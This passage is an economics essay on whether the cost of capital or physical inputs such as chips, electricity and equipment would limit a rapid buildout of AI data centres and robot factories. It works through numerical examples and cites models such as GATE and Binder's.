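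Suppose a company's first factory doubles the capital invested in it every eight years, and after five years the company has learned enough to build factories that double their capital every three. Its capital grows at 8.7% a year for the first five years and 23.1% for the next five, an average of 15.9%. If the company expects to keep the benefit of what it learns, it can afford to pay up to 15.9% for capital. If it expects rivals to copy its methods and compete away the later profits, it can afford only 8.7%. A cost of capital between those two figures would therefore stop the company from building the first factory only if it expects to be copied.

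### Chips and power plants

Higher rates affect long-lived assets most, as in the earlier comparison of a server with an ordinary machine. Calculated in the same way, a rise in the cost of capital from 5% to 10% has these effects on $1 billion of each asset:

| Asset | Value lost each year | Yearly cost at 5% | Yearly cost at 10% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 20% | $250 million | $300 million | 20% |
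| Average machinery and buildings | 6.5% | $115 million | $165 million | 43% |
| Power plant | 3% | $80 million | $130 million | 63% |

The middle row uses *GATE*'s default depreciation rate for ordinary capital, and the other two rates are illustrative. The cost of capital adds $50 million in every row, but most of the yearly cost of chips comes from how quickly they become obsolete.

Construction time makes the difference larger. If the power plant takes five years to build and the owner spends the money evenly over that time, interest builds up before the plant sells any electricity. The higher cost of capital then raises the plant's yearly cost from about $91 million to $169 million, or 86%. Chip plants also take years to build, so interest builds up on them too, even though the chips they make are short-lived.

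Data-centre owners could easily afford this rise in the cost of electricity. Suppose a data centre needs $800 million of chips and a $200 million power plant. When the cost of capital rises from 5% to 10%, the yearly cost of the whole project rises from $216 million to $266 million, but the power plant accounts for only $10 million of that $50 million increase. If an owner earns enough to cover the chips, slightly more expensive electricity is unlikely to make them cancel the project.

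A power plant may run for decades, but a data-centre company may want to promise payments for only ten or fifteen years. If AI disappoints, the chips will soon have lost most of their value anyway, but most of the plant's cost will still be unpaid. Lenders will therefore want either a higher return from the plant or a longer commitment from its customer.

### Where else the money could come from

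Large technology companies can keep building from their own profits even if lenders stop lending. A company that earns 30% on its capital and reinvests four-fifths of its profits grows by 24% a year without borrowing.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats the growth that robots' own earnings could fund as a soft lower bound on how fast the robot population could grow. Even at that rate, it estimates that the population could double within months. Returns high enough to fund such growth would also attract outside investment, so the population could grow faster still. At least at first, growth would depend only on how quickly factories could build robots.

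Companies whose robots already earn money can fund more factories by reinvesting their profits, but a new company whose first factory makes a loss has no profits to reinvest. Consumption smoothing could also still matter, because shareholders who expect to be rich later may prefer dividends now to more factories. Companies whose founders control most of the votes could ignore those shareholders for a while.

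Very high returns are the best reason to think the cost of capital won't matter for long. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. It pays for itself in six weeks. Raising the interest rate from 10% to 30% would add at most $700 to its cost over that time. If competition among robots cut the value of their work by 90%, the robot would still pay for itself in a little over a year.

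Before anyone knows whether the robots work, investors must consider the chance of failure. Suppose a project has a one-in-five chance of earning 60% a year and a four-in-five chance of earning 0%, with the investment keeping its value. The average return is 12%, so the project is worth funding at a cost of capital of 10% but not at 15%. Once the first robots succeed, the same project would be worth funding at almost any plausible rate.

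Governments could subsidize projects that private investors reject. At a 10% cost of capital, the $100 million factory with an eight-year doubling time loses $11 million over five years, or about $6.5 million in today's money. A government could cover that loss if it thought the knowledge gained was worth more. At 15%, the subsidy would have to be about $27 million.

Military competition gives governments another reason to fund factories. Binder calculates that if production doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival. The notes to Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* raise the possibility of losing the race to human-level AI but winning the race to industrial dominance. A government that believes this may not require each factory to earn a 10% return.

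State funding doesn't create more machines or workers, though. If the government borrows the money, it competes with other builders for funds and raises the interest rate they pay. If it raises taxes instead, it can force households to consume less, even when expected future wealth makes them want to consume more. This would solve the problem of low saving directly, but voters might object to higher taxes during a boom they expect to make them rich.

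The buildout could also take capital from other uses. *GATE* estimates the world's capital at $450 trillion and uses a depreciation rate of 6.5%, which means that replacing worn-out buildings and machines takes about $29 trillion a year. If owners put off a tenth of those replacements, they would free $2.9 trillion, almost four times what the five largest American builders of AI infrastructure expected to spend in 2026.

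In his model of the transition, Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Resources that would have gone to consumption or replacing old equipment go to robots and chips instead. Prices of physical goods rise at first, which leads factory owners to use idle capacity, and more people may work in factories for a while.

Cement, steel and electricians can be shifted quickly from other projects to the AI buildout. Specialised equipment is much harder to get this way, because money that would have paid for a new roof can't immediately produce a chip-making machine. Postponed repairs also have to be made eventually, so capital from other uses could pay for a few years of rapid building, but only where the builders can buy what they need.

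### Money or physical inputs

Physical limits and the cost of capital interact, because building faster makes each machine more expensive. *GATE* includes this effect with a formula for the cost of adding an amount I of working capital in a year to an existing stock K:

cost = I + aI²/(2K)

By default, a is one year. Adding 10% to the stock then costs 10.5% of its value, while doubling it costs 150%. An investor who spends an amount equal to the whole existing stock gets new capital worth only 73% of it and loses the other 27% to adjustment costs. (The paper's own explanation of this setting says that about 70% is lost, which doesn't match the formula.)

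When builders expand the stock of machines by 50% in a year, the last machine they add costs one and a half times its normal price. A machine that would have earned 30% at the normal price now earns 20%. A shortage of physical inputs can therefore make a project sensitive to interest rates that would not otherwise have affected it.

But if an input is in short supply and manufacturers can't expand production, a higher cost of capital may lower the input's price without slowing the buildout. Suppose a set of memory chips costs $100 to make, earns a data centre $60 a year and loses a quarter of its value annually. A builder who needs a 15% return will pay up to $150 for it. If the required return rises to 20%, the builder will pay only $133, but the manufacturer still sells every set at a profit. The number of chips in data centres falls only when the required return exceeds 35%, which pushes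 the price below the $100 manufacturing cost.

The lower price matters later because it cuts the manufacturer's profit on each set from $50 to $33. A new chip plant also costs more to finance, so the manufacturer has less reason to build one, and the shortage lasts longer.

Electricity is likely to be another bottleneck. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double after human-level AI arrives, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital. The next doubling takes two years. To double in four years, generation has to grow about 17% a year. In the earlier example with a 30% return on capital, people with a γ of 2 would save enough for 14.5% growth, so saving would be the tighter limit. People with a γ of 1 would save enough for 29% growth, so electricity would be the tighter limit. If the return rose to 60%, electricity would be the tighter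 limit in both cases.

The energy source also affects how quickly factories can copy themselves. One reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that a self-replicating factory running on solar panels would take longer to double than the paper estimates, because the panels must first produce the energy needed to build the copy. For example, if the panels need eighteen months to produce enough energy to build another factory and its panels, the factory can't double any faster than that on its own power. Binder finds that replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would make the doubling time of an automated economy closer to two years than one. With either doubling time, investment would still be profitable at a 30% cost of capital.

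Erdil and Besiroglu think that physical capital is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They note that China's economy has sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% in some years, so 30% growth would require only doubling China's highest rate, with AI to help. But China could copy technology and buy machines from richer countries. If the whole world tried to expand at once, there would be no outside supplier of machine tools or chip-making equipment.

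Large technology companies will probably run short of physical inputs before money. The five largest builders' spending in 2026 equals only about 2.5% of world saving, and rising prices for chips and electronic components suggest that builders have enough money to compete for scarce supplies. Money is the tighter limit for indebted data-centre operators, some of which had to cancel or shrink bond sales in 2026 when lenders refused their terms.

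The first robot factories and the power plants that serve them are more likely to run short of money than the hyperscalers' data centres. Early returns on these factories and plants may be only slightly above the cost of capital, and much of their income arrives years after the spending. If households save less because they expect AI to make them rich, the cost of capital would rise, and these projects would be among the first to lose funding. If investors reject a power plant in 2027 that might have opened in 2032, builders could be short of electricity in 2032 even if interest rates have fallen by then.
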